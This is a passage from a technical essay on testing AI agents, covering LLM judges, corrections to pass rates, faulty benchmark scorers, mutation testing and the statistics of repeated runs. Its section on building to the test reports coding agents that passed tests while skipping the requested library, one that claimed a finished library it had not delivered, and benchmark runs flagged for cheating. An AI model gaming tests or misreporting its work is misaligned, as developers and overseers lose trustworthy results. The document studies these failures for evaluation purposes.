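Defenders of judges can fairly object that "Was this run correct?" is a poor question because it combines reading the rulebook, finding the relevant facts and weighing the result. A tester can instead write a rubric with a separate question for each requirement, such as "Did the customer agree to this cancellation after the agent described it?", and use code to compare the dates and fares. Zhang and colleagues used a similar approach to measure how strongly an answer favoured a value. Direct scores were unreliable, so they used one prompt to generate a description for each score from 0 to 6 and another to match the answer to a description.

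Splitting the question into smaller ones increases the chance of a false alarm. If each of 20 questions wrongly fails 2% of correct runs, and the errors are independent, then $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or 33%, of correct runs fail at least one question.

The judge also needs the right evidence. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a refund desk and inserted single faults into correct runs, such as a refund without an eligibility check. Of the 300 faulty runs, 200 had exactly the same final reply as the correct version. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these 200, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so its flags did not separate faulty runs from correct ones.

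The same model, shown every step and told to check each one, flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones. This is the best evidence for the judges, though the desk has one short procedure and the airline's rulebook is much longer. The judge also caught only 9 of 50 false promises that Mohammadi had added to the replies. A majority vote over three verdicts didn't help, since voting reduces random variation but not errors the judge makes consistently. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged all the correct runs as well.

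Missing evidence can cause false alarms too. In some of Im's runs, a model had to approve each change before it took effect. The model rejected a valid change to an order five times because it couldn't confirm the order's status. The status began at character 950 of a tool result, but the software had passed on only the first 800 characters. Giving the model access to the database would avoid this, but more text alone may not help a weak judge, since GPT-4.1 mini did about equally badly with shortened and full transcripts.

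### Correcting a judge's pass rate

If a tester knows how often a judge errs, simple arithmetic can correct its overall pass rate. Let $a$ be the share of correct runs that the judge passes, $b$ the share of faulty runs that it fails, and $p$ the share of all runs that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the estimate

$$\text{true pass rate} = \frac{p + b - 1}{a + b - 1}.$$

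With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.7$, if the judge passes 60% of runs, the implied true pass rate is $0.3 / 0.6 = 50\%$. If the agent's true pass rate then rises to 90%, the judge passes only 84% of runs, so the uncorrected figures show an improvement of 24 percentage points instead of 40.

People have to label some runs to estimate $a$ and $b$. Suppose they label 100 correct and 100 faulty runs. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives the 50% estimate a margin of about ±9 percentage points, no matter how many runs the judge scores. Labelling 200 random runs and ignoring the judge would give a margin of ±7 points. Calibration is therefore worthwhile only if the judge is more accurate than this one, or if the tester can reuse the labels on later versions of the agent.

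The correction also fails for a judge that passes nearly everything. Im's figures for whether the agent handled the request correctly imply $a \approx 0.97$ and $b \approx 0.08$ for GPT-4.1 mini. The denominator is about 0.04, so an error of one percentage point in $p$ moves the estimate by more than 20 percentage points. For Sol without the rulebook, the same error moves it by about two points.

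The airline can't use a corrected pass rate to identify which customers lost their bookings, because the correction leaves the individual verdicts unchanged. The correction also relies on the human labels. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) warns that calibration inherits their limitations, and Im's annotators often disagreed about the rulebook. The correction still works if a new version of the agent makes more or fewer mistakes, provided $a$ and $b$ stay the same. If the new version makes a different kind of mistake, such as false promises instead of skipped checks, $b$ may change sharply, and people have to label new runs to find out whether it has.

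## How can the tests themselves be checked?

An automatic scorer returns pass or fail for every run, even when a person would say they couldn't tell whether the agent handled the request correctly. Nothing in the verdict shows whether it is wrong. Developers also rarely test their scorers, because they treat the score as the definition of success.

A test can be wrong in four common ways. Most of the examples come from *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026).

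- The reference answer can be wrong. In the tax part of RuleArena, a benchmark of rule-based decisions, one line of the form says to enter zero if the result is negative. The program that computed the reference answers ignores this. In one case it carries −$1,090 forward and arrives at a refund of $387, when the taxpayer owes $703.
- The scorer can reject a correct answer. In a tax task from LegalBench, a collection of legal benchmarks, the scorer deletes decimal points, so it reads $259,487.13 as $25,948,713.
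- The scorer can accept a run that breaks the rules. A scheduling task in WorkArena++, a benchmark of office work, allows at most one hour between consecutive requests, but the scorer allows 24.
- An agent can pass by doing nothing. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an earlier study in which do-nothing agents passed 38% of airline booking tasks. The likely reason is that the right response to many airline requests is a refusal, which leaves the database unchanged. To fail such an agent, the test would also have to check that it told the customer "no".

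### An audit of nine benchmarks

Xiao and Cai audited nine public benchmarks in which a system applies written rules to a case. They compared the reference answers with the rules, ran the reference programs, and gave the scorers made-up answers to see which passed. For each fault, they recorded the case, the rule, and a control that isolated the faulty part.

Another check is to search for identical inputs with different labels, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. PolicyGuardBench labels whether a recorded run violates a rule, and its test set contains 60 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels. A system that always gives the same answer to the same input must therefore disagree with at least 61 of the 11,545 labels. That is only about 0.5%, but the check misses wrong labels that don't contradict another label.

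Some faults in reference programs stay hidden because the answer is still correct. In a case from DeonticBench, a benchmark of legal rules, Alice can claim a $2,000 exemption for herself and another for her father. The reference program counts her father twice and leaves Alice out, so the total is still $4,000. The same program would probably give a taxpayer without dependants no exemption.

Other scorers check only part of the task. In TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, one task requires the agent to tell each manager what some equipment costs and whether the budget covers it. Messages that give the right cost but the wrong answer about the budget still get full credit.

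To measure the effect on scores, Xiao and Cai collected answers from three models and scored the same answers before and after repairing the benchmark:

| Model | RuleArena tax (of 300) | LegalBench tax (of 96) | ConditionalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 209 → 224 | 8 → 91 | 58.6% → 58.6% |
| GPT6 Luna | 241 → 261 | 9 → 87 | 52.3% → 47.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 → 220 | 8 → 88 | 58.0% → 47.2% |

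On the LegalBench task, models that appeared to fail nearly every case had answered about nine in ten correctly. On ConditionalQA, which asks questions about policy documents, the scorer left out any question for which a model gave no valid answer. This inflated Gemma's score, because it gave no valid answer to 53 of the 285 questions. Gemma seemed about as good as Haiku until the repaired scorer counted those as failures. One of Haiku's tax answers also lost credit, because Haiku's errors had happened to lead it to the same answer as an incorrect reference.

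A faulty reference can also mislead the model. OpenExempt, a bankruptcy benchmark, gives models some intermediate amounts as solved steps. On a simplified version of the task, Haiku answered 50 of 69 cases correctly with the published amounts, 68 with corrected ones, and all 69 with none. The effect varied between models, as Gemma got 65, 64 and 69 in the same three conditions.

Xiao and Cai chose benchmarks whose materials they could inspect and read only selected cases closely. Their audit shows that such faults exist and can matter a lot, but not how common they are.

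### Planting faults in a scorer

An audit on its own can't show how many faults it has missed. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, measured this by inserting faults into a scorer and counting how many of them eight checks detected.

Five of the checks concern side effects. Scoring a run must not change the database, and scoring it twice must give the same result. The order in which runs are scored must not affect the results. If the scorer crashes, it must restore the database and report the error. After the conversation, the database must still be as the agent left it. The other three checks use runs with a known verdict. A run in which the agent does nothing must fail, as must one in which it says the right words without making the changes. The reference solution must pass, and so must a run that gives an accepted alternative spelling of an answer.

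Chen planted seven kinds of fault, such as a scorer that passes everything or one that ignores the database. These came in 21 variants. Chen tried each on three targets: the retail and airline parts of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and a small artificial domain. That makes 63 combinations:

| Faulty scorer compared with the original in trial runs | Combinations | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Behaved differently | 57 | 54 |
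| No difference found | 6 | 2 |
| All | 63 | 56 |

The checks detected 56 of all 63 combinations, or 89%. Leaving out the six unclear combinations gives 54 of 57, or 95%, which is fairer if those six faults made no difference to behaviour. But the checks detected two of the six and raised no alarm on the original scorer, so those two faults must have changed its behaviour. The checks detected at least one variant of every kind of fault on every target, so a coarser summary by kind of fault and target would have shown 100% detection.

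The three misses among the 57 are the same variant on each target, a scorer that suppresses its own errors. The crash check detects crashes only through reported errors, so it recorded "not applicable" instead of flagging the scorer.

Chen devised both the faults and the checks, so the 89% figure is weak evidence about unanticipated faults. All eight checks missed a fault that was not in the original design. In that fault, the scorer looks for a required number anywhere in the reply, so it accepts 1500 when the answer is 150.

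A real fault had already affected Chen's experiments. To work out the correct final state, τ-bench's scorer resets the database and replays the reference solution, but it never restores the agent's version. The first score is unaffected because the scorer records the agent's state before the reset. However, Chen's software scored each run again after the conversation ended. This second check compared the reference state with itself, so an agent that only said goodbye would have passed the database check.

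To correct the scores, Chen used a clean database to replay the tool calls recorded in 4,320 runs. The success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The drop varied by agent, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went from narrowly first of four, with 98.0%, to third, with 64.4%.

The same scorer can add the reference solution's actions to the log. Chen cites a bug report of such additions in 1,523 of 2,334 airline records in a public archive. A trace check on those records could credit an agent with a lookup it never made.

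### What τ²-bench leaves unchecked

A scorer can work correctly and still not check most of the rulebook. In the retail part of τ²-bench, the agent must verify the customer's identity before looking up products. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* found 17 runs that broke this rule, and 13 of them got full marks. The harm was probably small, since product details are hardly secret. The scorer also doesn't check a rule in both the retail and airline rulebooks that allows only one tool call at a time. Agents made several at once in 34.5% of the airline turns that used tools.

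Many rules also have few tests. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* used two language models to judge which rulebook items the airline tasks in τ³-bench challenge, for example by having the customer ask for something forbidden. The share of items challenged by at least three tasks was 31% by one model's count and 46% by the other's. Items challenged by only one or two tasks count as unchallenged, so the share that no task challenges is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest.

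The first section followed Im in giving the near-miss rate as 8 to 17% of state-changing calls, but in the original paper Rabinovich and colleagues counted runs, not calls. They ran six models on 50 airline tasks, four times each. A run was a near miss if it ended in the correct state but the agent had changed the database without first looking up the facts that the rules depend on. Among runs with at least one change, the share of near misses ranged from 8.4% for Qwen2.5-72b to 17.3% for GPT5-chat.

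These runs skipped a check, but their outcomes were allowed. In one example, a customer truthfully says that they booked that morning, and the agent cancels the booking without checking the date. If another customer lied about this, the same agent would make a forbidden cancellation.

The percentages also understate how often passing runs were lucky, because their totals include failed runs. Qwen2.5-72b changed the database in 144 runs but passed only about 78 of its 200 runs, so its 12 near misses are at least 15% of the passing runs in which it changed the database.

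Rabinovich and colleagues used a program to detect near misses, and tested it against about 400 runs that one of them had labelled by hand. Code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched all the labels. Code written by GPT-5.1 Codex also found every near miss, but more than half of its alarms were false, and it would have raised the measured near-miss rate for one agent from 7% of all runs to 17%.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) does count calls, and reports that in passing runs of tasks that required a change, an ordinary agent skipped a required lookup before 25.4% of its changes in the airline part and 47.6% in the retail part. How much a skipped lookup matters depends on the tool. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) contrasts the airline's permissive cancellation tool with a retail one that returns an error unless the order is still pending, so an agent that skips the lookup there can't cancel an order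 that is no longer pending.

### Mutants of a trained policy

Planting faults can also show whether a test suite would detect a bad policy. Rehan did this for language-model agents by altering their prompts. A car controller has no prompt, and a tester can't plant a fault in a neural network by changing a line of code, so *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) plants the faults in the training process instead.

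The fault can affect the training environment, the learning algorithm or the policy network. Examples include a wrong loss function (the formula that training tries to minimise) and a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's weights). A fault can apply at every training step or only at some. For the car, an environment fault might double the reported length of one gap in ten. The policy trained with the fault is the mutant. The tester runs the same tests on it and on a normally trained policy, and the suite "kills" the mutant if the results are clearly different.

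Some mutants are impossible to kill because the fault does no harm. For example, a controller trained with a different optimiser may drive just as well as the original. Training is also partly random, so a small difference between a mutant and the original may not come from the fault. *muPRL* (2024), a mutation testing tool, discards a fault as "likely equivalent" if the training data can't separate the mutants from the originals. It also discards trivial mutants, which fail more than 90% of test situations on average, because almost any suite would kill them.

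These exclusions can change the score a lot. Suppose a tester makes 100 mutants, of which 20 are equivalent and 30 are trivial. The suite kills 64, including all the trivial ones:

| Mutants counted | Killed | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 64 | 64% |
| Without the equivalent ones | 64 of 80 | 80% |
| Without the equivalent or trivial ones | 34 of 50 | 68% |

The last figure is the most useful, but it depends on sorting the mutants correctly. If the training drives were all dry, a mutant whose fault shows only in rain looks equivalent to the original, and the tester discards it even though a test in the rain would kill it. The score then leaves out some of the faults that are hardest to find. Each mutant also requires another round of training, which is practical for a small controller but not for a large language model. This is a good reason to alter a language model's prompts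 instead, though altered prompts can't imitate faults from training.

### When a system is built to pass

Even a sound test suite becomes weaker evidence once someone uses it to build the system. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave two coding agents, based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, a working data table for web pages. The agents had to rebuild it in another web framework as a library other programmers could reuse. A set of 222 tests checked whether the new table behaved like the original.

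The tests ran in a browser, so they needed a demo page that displayed the table. A good solution would build the library and have the demo use it. Each agent made three attempts under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total. In the first, the agents had no access to the tests. In the second, they could run the tests and see which ones failed but couldn't read the test code, and their instructions called the tests "a development aid, not … the goal". The third was the same as the second, but without that warning.

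Without the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. With the tests, 11 of 12 runs produced libraries that passed 221 or 222. In the remaining run, the agent never ran the tests, and its library passed 161.

Ma and colleagues then read the code for four parts of the table, such as sorting and column resizing. In 7 of the 11 runs with near-perfect scores, the demo contained its own copy of at least one part, and the library's version was missing or unused. One GPT-5.5 run reported a finished library with sorting and selection, but delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library.

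To confirm this, the researchers replaced library functions with versions that did nothing. This is again mutation testing, with a fault so large that any relevant test should fail. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed because the demo never called the library. In a Claude run that had also scored 222, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

Other work that the tests didn't measure also suffered. Each of the three libraries Claude built without the tests came with 10 or 11 test files of its own and the file needed to publish it. None of the six Claude runs with access to the tests produced either, even when the library itself was sound.

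The study covers one task and two agents, so it can't show how common the problem is. The tests also made it easy to neglect the library, because they covered only the demo. A test that used the library directly would probably have prevented the worst cases, though agents might then have neglected something else that was left untested.

These agents passed the tests in a way that missed the purpose of the task, but they didn't break into the test code or fake the results. Other agents seem to cheat. Ma and colleagues cite ProgramBench, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs. Its makers report that 20 to 36% of the stronger models' runs were flagged for cheating. A flag isn't proof, but a tester can't assume that an agent passed honestly.

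### Hidden tests, new tests and audits

The usual remedy is to hide some tests from whoever builds the system. Rehan's hidden tests, for example, exposed failures in prompts that had passed every visible test. But hiding only the test code is not enough if the builder can still run the tests repeatedly. The agents that Ma and colleagues studied never saw the code but could run the tests without limit, and one ran them 114 times.

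Hidden tests also become less reliable when developers use them repeatedly to choose between versions. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of the airline agent on 50 hidden tests and keeps the one with the best score. If every version has an independent 80% chance of passing each test, the best of the 20 will still score about 90% on average, by luck. The developer needs another set of tests, used only once, to find out that the chosen version is no better than the others.

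Replacing the tests regularly helps against this, and against models that have memorised published answers. A generator of random customers, like the one for the property-based test, can produce new tests with little effort. But every new test needs an oracle that may itself be wrong, and this year's scores can be compared with last year's only if both systems take the same tests. New tests of the same kind also have the same gaps. For example, 222 similar tests in place of Ma and colleagues' 222 browser tests would also have missed the unused libraries.

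An audit can check things that the tests don't, as replacing the library functions did. Audits take skilled work, so auditors usually examine only a sample. An audit also has to be independent of the original tests. When Xiao and Cai reran OpenExempt's code, they got the same wrong amounts because the mistake was in the code.

Writing the check a second time from the rules is more effective. This is how *Write Once, Check Many* found that its labelling program had matched lookups with the wrong results. In RuleArena, two programs disagreed because only one applied the rule about entering zero. Comparing them would have exposed the wrong references. A second version won't help if both authors misread an unclear rule the same way, for instance by assuming cancelling a booking doesn't need the customer's "yes".

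An airline with little time for audits could start with two dummy agents, one that does nothing and one that cancels every booking it is asked about. If both pass a test about cancellations, the test doesn't distinguish permitted cancellations from forbidden ones.

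## How many runs does a verdict need?

An airline agent that wrongly cancels a booking in one conversation out of ten will pass a sound test 90% of the time, so a single pass can't distinguish it from an agent that never makes the mistake. The tester has to estimate the pass probability from repeated runs and decide how precise that estimate needs to be.

### What a clean record rules out

If a policy fails each run with probability $F$, and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ passes in a row is $(1-F)^n$. After $n$ clean runs, the tester can ask how high $F$ could be before such a record became too unlikely to believe. At 95% confidence, the cut-off is a chance of 5%. Solving $(1-F)^n = 0.05$ gives the highest failure rate that the record still allows:

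$$F_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs, all passed | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If all $n$ runs pass, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is close to $3/n$ for $n$ of about 30 or more. After fifty passes in fifty runs, an airline with 10,000 cancellation requests a month could still get 580 of them wrong. To rule out a failure rate above 0.1% at the same confidence level, the tester needs about 3,000 runs if none fail, or about 4,700 if one fails.

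The best-known use of this formula dates from 2016, when Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove themselves. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013, so $F$ is $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ per mile. The number of miles without a death is then

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275\ \text{million}.$$

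A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. This is optimistic, because a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would get that far without a death only 5% of the time. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes much longer. A count of $x$ deaths has a relative margin of about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$, so a 20% margin requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human death rate.

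When Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles, Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling them. Distance is now less of an obstacle. At the same pace, the 3,067 cars in Waymo's school-bus recall would cover 275 million miles in about five months. But the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out, in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that the calculation also assumes that neither the car nor its use changes during the driving.

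### Pass rules that admit weak policies

Teams often allow for variation with a rule such as "at least 9 of 10 runs must pass". The chance of meeting this rule depends on the true pass rate:

| True pass rate | Chance of at least 9 passes in 10 |
|---|---|
| 70% | 15% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 91% |

A rule of "at least 9 of 10" accepts a policy with an 80% pass rate in 38% of trials and rejects one with a 90% pass rate in 26%. A rule of "at least 90 of 100" accepts the weaker policy in only 0.6% of trials, but it rejects the 90% policy in 42%, because that policy's true rate is at the threshold. More runs can't fix this, so the tester has to set the threshold somewhat below the rate they expect the policy to reach, or accept that some trials won't settle the question.

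Large test suites can raise frequent false alarms. If 100 independent tests each pass 99% of the time, they all pass in only $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, of attempts. A team that requires every test to pass would block most releases even if nothing had got worse. For the whole suite to pass 95% of the time, each test would have to pass 99.95% of the time. Rerunning failed tests until they pass reduces false alarms but also hides faults. An agent that fails half the time will pass at least one of three attempts 87.5% of the time.

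### All of k attempts, or at least one

If a policy passes a task with probability $p$, its chances over $k$ independent attempts are

$$\Pr(\text{all pass}) = p^k, \qquad \Pr(\text{at least one passes}) = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Papers usually write the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed as pass^k, and the probability that at least one succeeds as pass@k. For $p = 0.8$ and $k = 5$, these are 33% and 99.97%. pass@k is a fair measure when something can pick out the good attempt, as when a programmer runs five candidate patches against a test suite. It doesn't suit the airline agent, because a later refusal doesn't undo an earlier cancellation.

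The average pass rate does not determine what share of tasks an agent solves on every attempt, or what share it solves at least once. Suppose one agent always solves half its tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both average 50%. Over three attempts, the first agent solves 50% of tasks every time and 50% at least once, while the second solves 12.5% every time and 87.5% at least once.

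In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing bookings and updating insurance claims. Qwen3.8-27B had an average success rate of 52%, solving 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5% and solved 47.5% every time. With a 66.5% chance on every task, it would have solved almost none of them 20 times in a row, so its successes must be concentrated on tasks it can nearly always do. Even for those tasks, 20 clean runs allow a failure rate of up to 14%.

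Two models can solve the same share of tasks at least once across several runs but differ in how many they solve every time. In one condition of *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on underspecified requests, GPT-Sol and GLM-5.3 each solved 49.0% of tasks at least once in three runs, but GPT-Sol solved 25.5% all three times and GLM-5.3 solved 31.3%.

When a tester has more than $k$ runs, there is a better estimate than raising the observed pass rate to the power $k$. If $c$ of $n$ runs passed, the standard formula, which *WRIT* (2026) also uses, is

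$$\widehat{\Pr}(\text{all } k \text{ pass}) = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The chance that a policy passes all of $k$ new runs can be estimated from recorded runs as the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain only passes. With 8 passes in 10 runs and $k = 3$, this gives $56/120$, or 47%. The simpler estimate, $0.8^3$, gives 51% and is too high on average.

A single recorded pass is also likely to overstate the agent's reliability. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran benchmark tasks five times each. Tasks with a recorded pass tended to score lower on the reruns and tasks with a recorded failure tended to score higher, while the average over all tasks barely changed. Of 24 tasks that passed at least once, 12 passed every time. A developer who looked only at the overall score would conclude that the runs were stable.

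### Are more capable agents more consistent?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared consistency with average success in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, five times each. The researchers excluded the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. They set the temperature to zero where they could, which meant that much of the variation came from other sources, such as rounding differences on busy servers.

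For each task with an observed pass rate $\hat p$, their outcome consistency is

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2,$$

averaged over tasks. A task that always passes or always fails scores 1. Four passes in five score 0.36, and three in five score 0.04.

Average success rose steadily over the two years, but consistency stayed low for all models. An overall reliability score, which also covers robustness to changes in the input and how well agents predict their own success, improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Across runs, agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order. A trace check that depends on the order of calls may therefore need more runs than one that only detects a forbidden call.

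Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs vary more. The formula may also be part of the reason, because it gives a perfect score for failing every time, so a weak model scores high on tasks that are far beyond it. Five runs are too few to measure consistency well on any one task. A policy that passes exactly half the time should score 0, but after five runs it scores 0.2 on average.

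Still, the distinction matters in practice. An airline can route requests to a person if it knows the agent always gets them wrong, but not if the agent approves a refund on three attempts and denies the same refund on the other two.

### More runs or more tasks?

Repeating a task many times gives a precise pass rate for that task only. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty in an average over $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each:

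$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{1}{M}\left(v + \frac{w}{N}\right).$$

Here $v$ is the variance of the true pass probabilities across tasks, and $w$ is the average of $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single run's result. More runs shrink only the second term.

Suppose the agent passes half of all possible tasks 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, so that $v = 0.09$ and $w = 0.15$. With 50 tasks and four runs each, the average has a 95% margin of about ±10 percentage points. Using the same 200 conversations on 200 different tasks reduces the margin to ±7. With 50 tasks, even unlimited runs leave a margin of ±8. Repeated runs are still needed to identify which tasks the agent solves only sometimes, and to compare two versions on a fixed set of tasks.

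The formula treats the tasks as a random draw from customer requests. Benchmark authors usually pick tasks deliberately, and Milletarì and Kundu warn that more runs can't correct an unrepresentative mix. In their example, an agent passes one kind of task 20% of the time and another 80%. A benchmark with equal numbers of each gives a pass rate of 50%. If three quarters of real requests are the harder kind, the true rate is $0.75 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.8 = 35\%$.

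### Stopping when the evidence is enough

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts the cost of a complex run with a leading model at $5 to $15, so running each of 50 tests 100 times would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Checking the results every few runs and stopping as soon as they look convincing could save money, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Five evenly spaced checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, give an overall rate of about 14%.

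A sequential test sets its limits so that the tester can check after every run. The standard one is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. It keeps a running score of how much better the results fit a bad policy than a good one. Suppose a good airline agent passes 90% of the time and a bad one 80%. Each run changes the score by

$$\text{pass: } \ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} = -0.118, \qquad \text{failure: } \ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} = +0.693.$$

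Suppose the tester wants to limit the chance of rejecting a good agent to about 5% and the chance of accepting a bad one to about 10%. The tester then accepts the agent once the score falls to $\ln(0.10/0.95) = -2.25$ and rejects it once the score reaches $\ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89$. Twenty passes in a row are enough to accept, and five failures in a row are enough to reject. When the results are mixed, one failure cancels about six passes.

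A test with a fixed number of runs needs about 100 runs for the same error rates. The sequential test needs about 54 on average by Wald's formulas, whether the agent is good or bad. (Bhardwaj gives 52 and 34, but the second figure doesn't match the paper's formula.) If the true rate is about 85%, the average rises to about 80, because the results don't clearly favour either verdict. Comparing two versions takes more runs, since the tester knows neither rate in advance. Detecting a drop from 90% to 80% with a fixed number of runs takes about 215 runs of each version.

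### AgentAssay's verdicts and savings

Bhardwaj's tool, AgentAssay, adds a third verdict to pass and fail. It computes a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate with the Wilson formula, which works better for small samples than the usual "plus or minus" calculation. If the whole interval is at or above the required rate, the agent passes. If the whole interval is below it, the agent fails. Otherwise the result is "inconclusive", and a person decides about the release. With a required rate of 85%, an agent that keeps passing 90% of its runs gets these verdicts:

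| Passes | Lower end of the interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 79% | inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 83% | inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 85.1% | pass |

Mutation testing also has to allow for chance differences between runs. AgentAssay counts a mutant as detected if, on at least one test, any of these is true:

- its verdict differs from the original's;
- its pass rate differs by a set minimum and the difference is statistically significant;
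- the distribution of its outputs or actions differs significantly, even if the pass rate is the same.

The first criterion is too easy to meet. An agent with a true pass rate of 90% gets a "pass" in about 56% of batches of 200 runs, and nearly always "inconclusive" in the rest. Two batches from the same unchanged agent therefore get different verdicts about half the time, and when they do, the second batch would count as a detected mutant. Under the third criterion, a test suite can get credit for detecting a mutant that only writes longer replies. A tester could measure such errors by entering an unmodified copy of the agent as a mutant and counting how often it is recorded as detected.

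Bhardwaj tried the sequential test with four models on shopping, customer-support and coding tasks. It stopped after 22 runs instead of 100, which is 78% fewer. Every run passed, so the test stopped after the same number of runs each time. The result shows how quickly the test accepts an agent that never fails, but not how quickly it detects one that has got worse. Experiments with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation.

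AgentAssay can also compare "fingerprints", which summarise each run in 14 numbers such as its length, cost and use of tools. Bhardwaj reports that this detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, compared with 0% for pass/fail tests. The pass/fail tests had nothing to detect because there were no failures, and a change in length or cost may not be a fault. The paper's headline saving of 100% comes from analysing stored runs instead of making new ones. That works for checking old runs against a new rule, but a new version of the agent has no stored runs yet, as Bhardwaj notes.

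### Runs that don't count separately

All these formulas assume that the runs are independent and come from the conditions in which the policy will be used. Either assumption can fail unnoticed. If the model's provider caches replies, 50 identical requests may return the same reply 50 times, which gives no more information than a single run. If the provider updates the model during testing, the results mix two policies.

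Reliability engineers call the second requirement an operational profile, the mix of demands a system will face. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents have no fixed profile, because they may encounter any web page, tool or instruction. This is convincing for a general assistant, but an airline can estimate its profile by drawing test requests at random from last month's conversations. Customers may still behave differently once they know they are talking to a machine.

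A failure search breaks both assumptions on purpose. It favours inputs that are likely to cause failures, and it chooses each input in light of the previous results. Suppose 2% of customers keep arguing after a refusal. The agent makes a mistake with 30% of them and with 1% of everyone else, so its true failure rate is

$$0.02 \times 0.30 + 0.98 \times 0.01 = 1.6\%.$$

When a search shows that arguing causes failures, 400 of its 500 runs go to customers who argue. About 121 runs fail, a rate of 24%. This rate doesn't estimate how often failures would occur with the airline's actual customers, because the search favoured customers who argue.

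Weighting can correct this. Each run counts in proportion to how common its kind of customer is in use, relative to the tests:

$$\hat F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i f_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\text{share in use}}{\text{share in the tests}},$$

where $f_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Customers who argue get a weight of $0.02/0.8 = 0.025$, and the others get $0.98/0.2 = 4.9$. With 120 failures in the first group and one in the second, the estimate is

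$$\frac{120 \times 0.025 + 1 \times 4.9}{500} = 1.6\%.$$

The estimate is right on average but imprecise, because the one failure with an ordinary customer carries more weight than the other 120 combined. Its margin of error is roughly ±1.9 percentage points, compared with ±1.1 for 500 customers drawn at random. Weighting reduces the number of runs needed when nearly all failures come from the rare group. If ordinary customers never caused a failure, the margin from the same 500 runs would be less than a seventh of a random sample's.

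The tester must also know how likely each input was to be chosen, and every input that can cause a failure must have had some chance of being chosen. Most searches meet neither condition, because they move from one failure to similar inputs and may never visit large parts of the input space. It is safer to use the search only to identify which kinds of customer cause failures, then draw new customers at random within each kind and weight those results.

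## Does neuron coverage show that a network has been tested enough?

After 300 clean runs, a tester knows roughly how high the failure rate could still be, but not whether the runs missed part of the system. For ordinary software, programmers check this with code coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Suppose the airline's booking software had a function that applied the four grounds for cancelling. If no test includes a business-class ticket, the line for business class never runs, and a coverage tool lists it as untested.

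Coverage is much less informative about the lines that did run. If someone typed 42 hours instead of 24, a test with a booking made five hours ago runs the faulty line and passes. Aviation software at the highest level of risk must meet a stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage, which Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) explain in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*. The tests must show that each condition can change the decision on its own. For the airline's cancellation rules, six of the 32 combinations of facts are enough, and they include the two refusals that Ana's scenario left out.

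Code coverage doesn't show whether a neural network has been tested enough, because almost every input runs the same code. The program carries out the same series of multiplications and additions whether a car's camera shows an empty road or a child. What the network has learned is stored in its weights, which are data rather than code. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten random inputs through each of 15 networks, three of which steer a car from camera images, and every network reached 100% line coverage.

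### Counting active neurons

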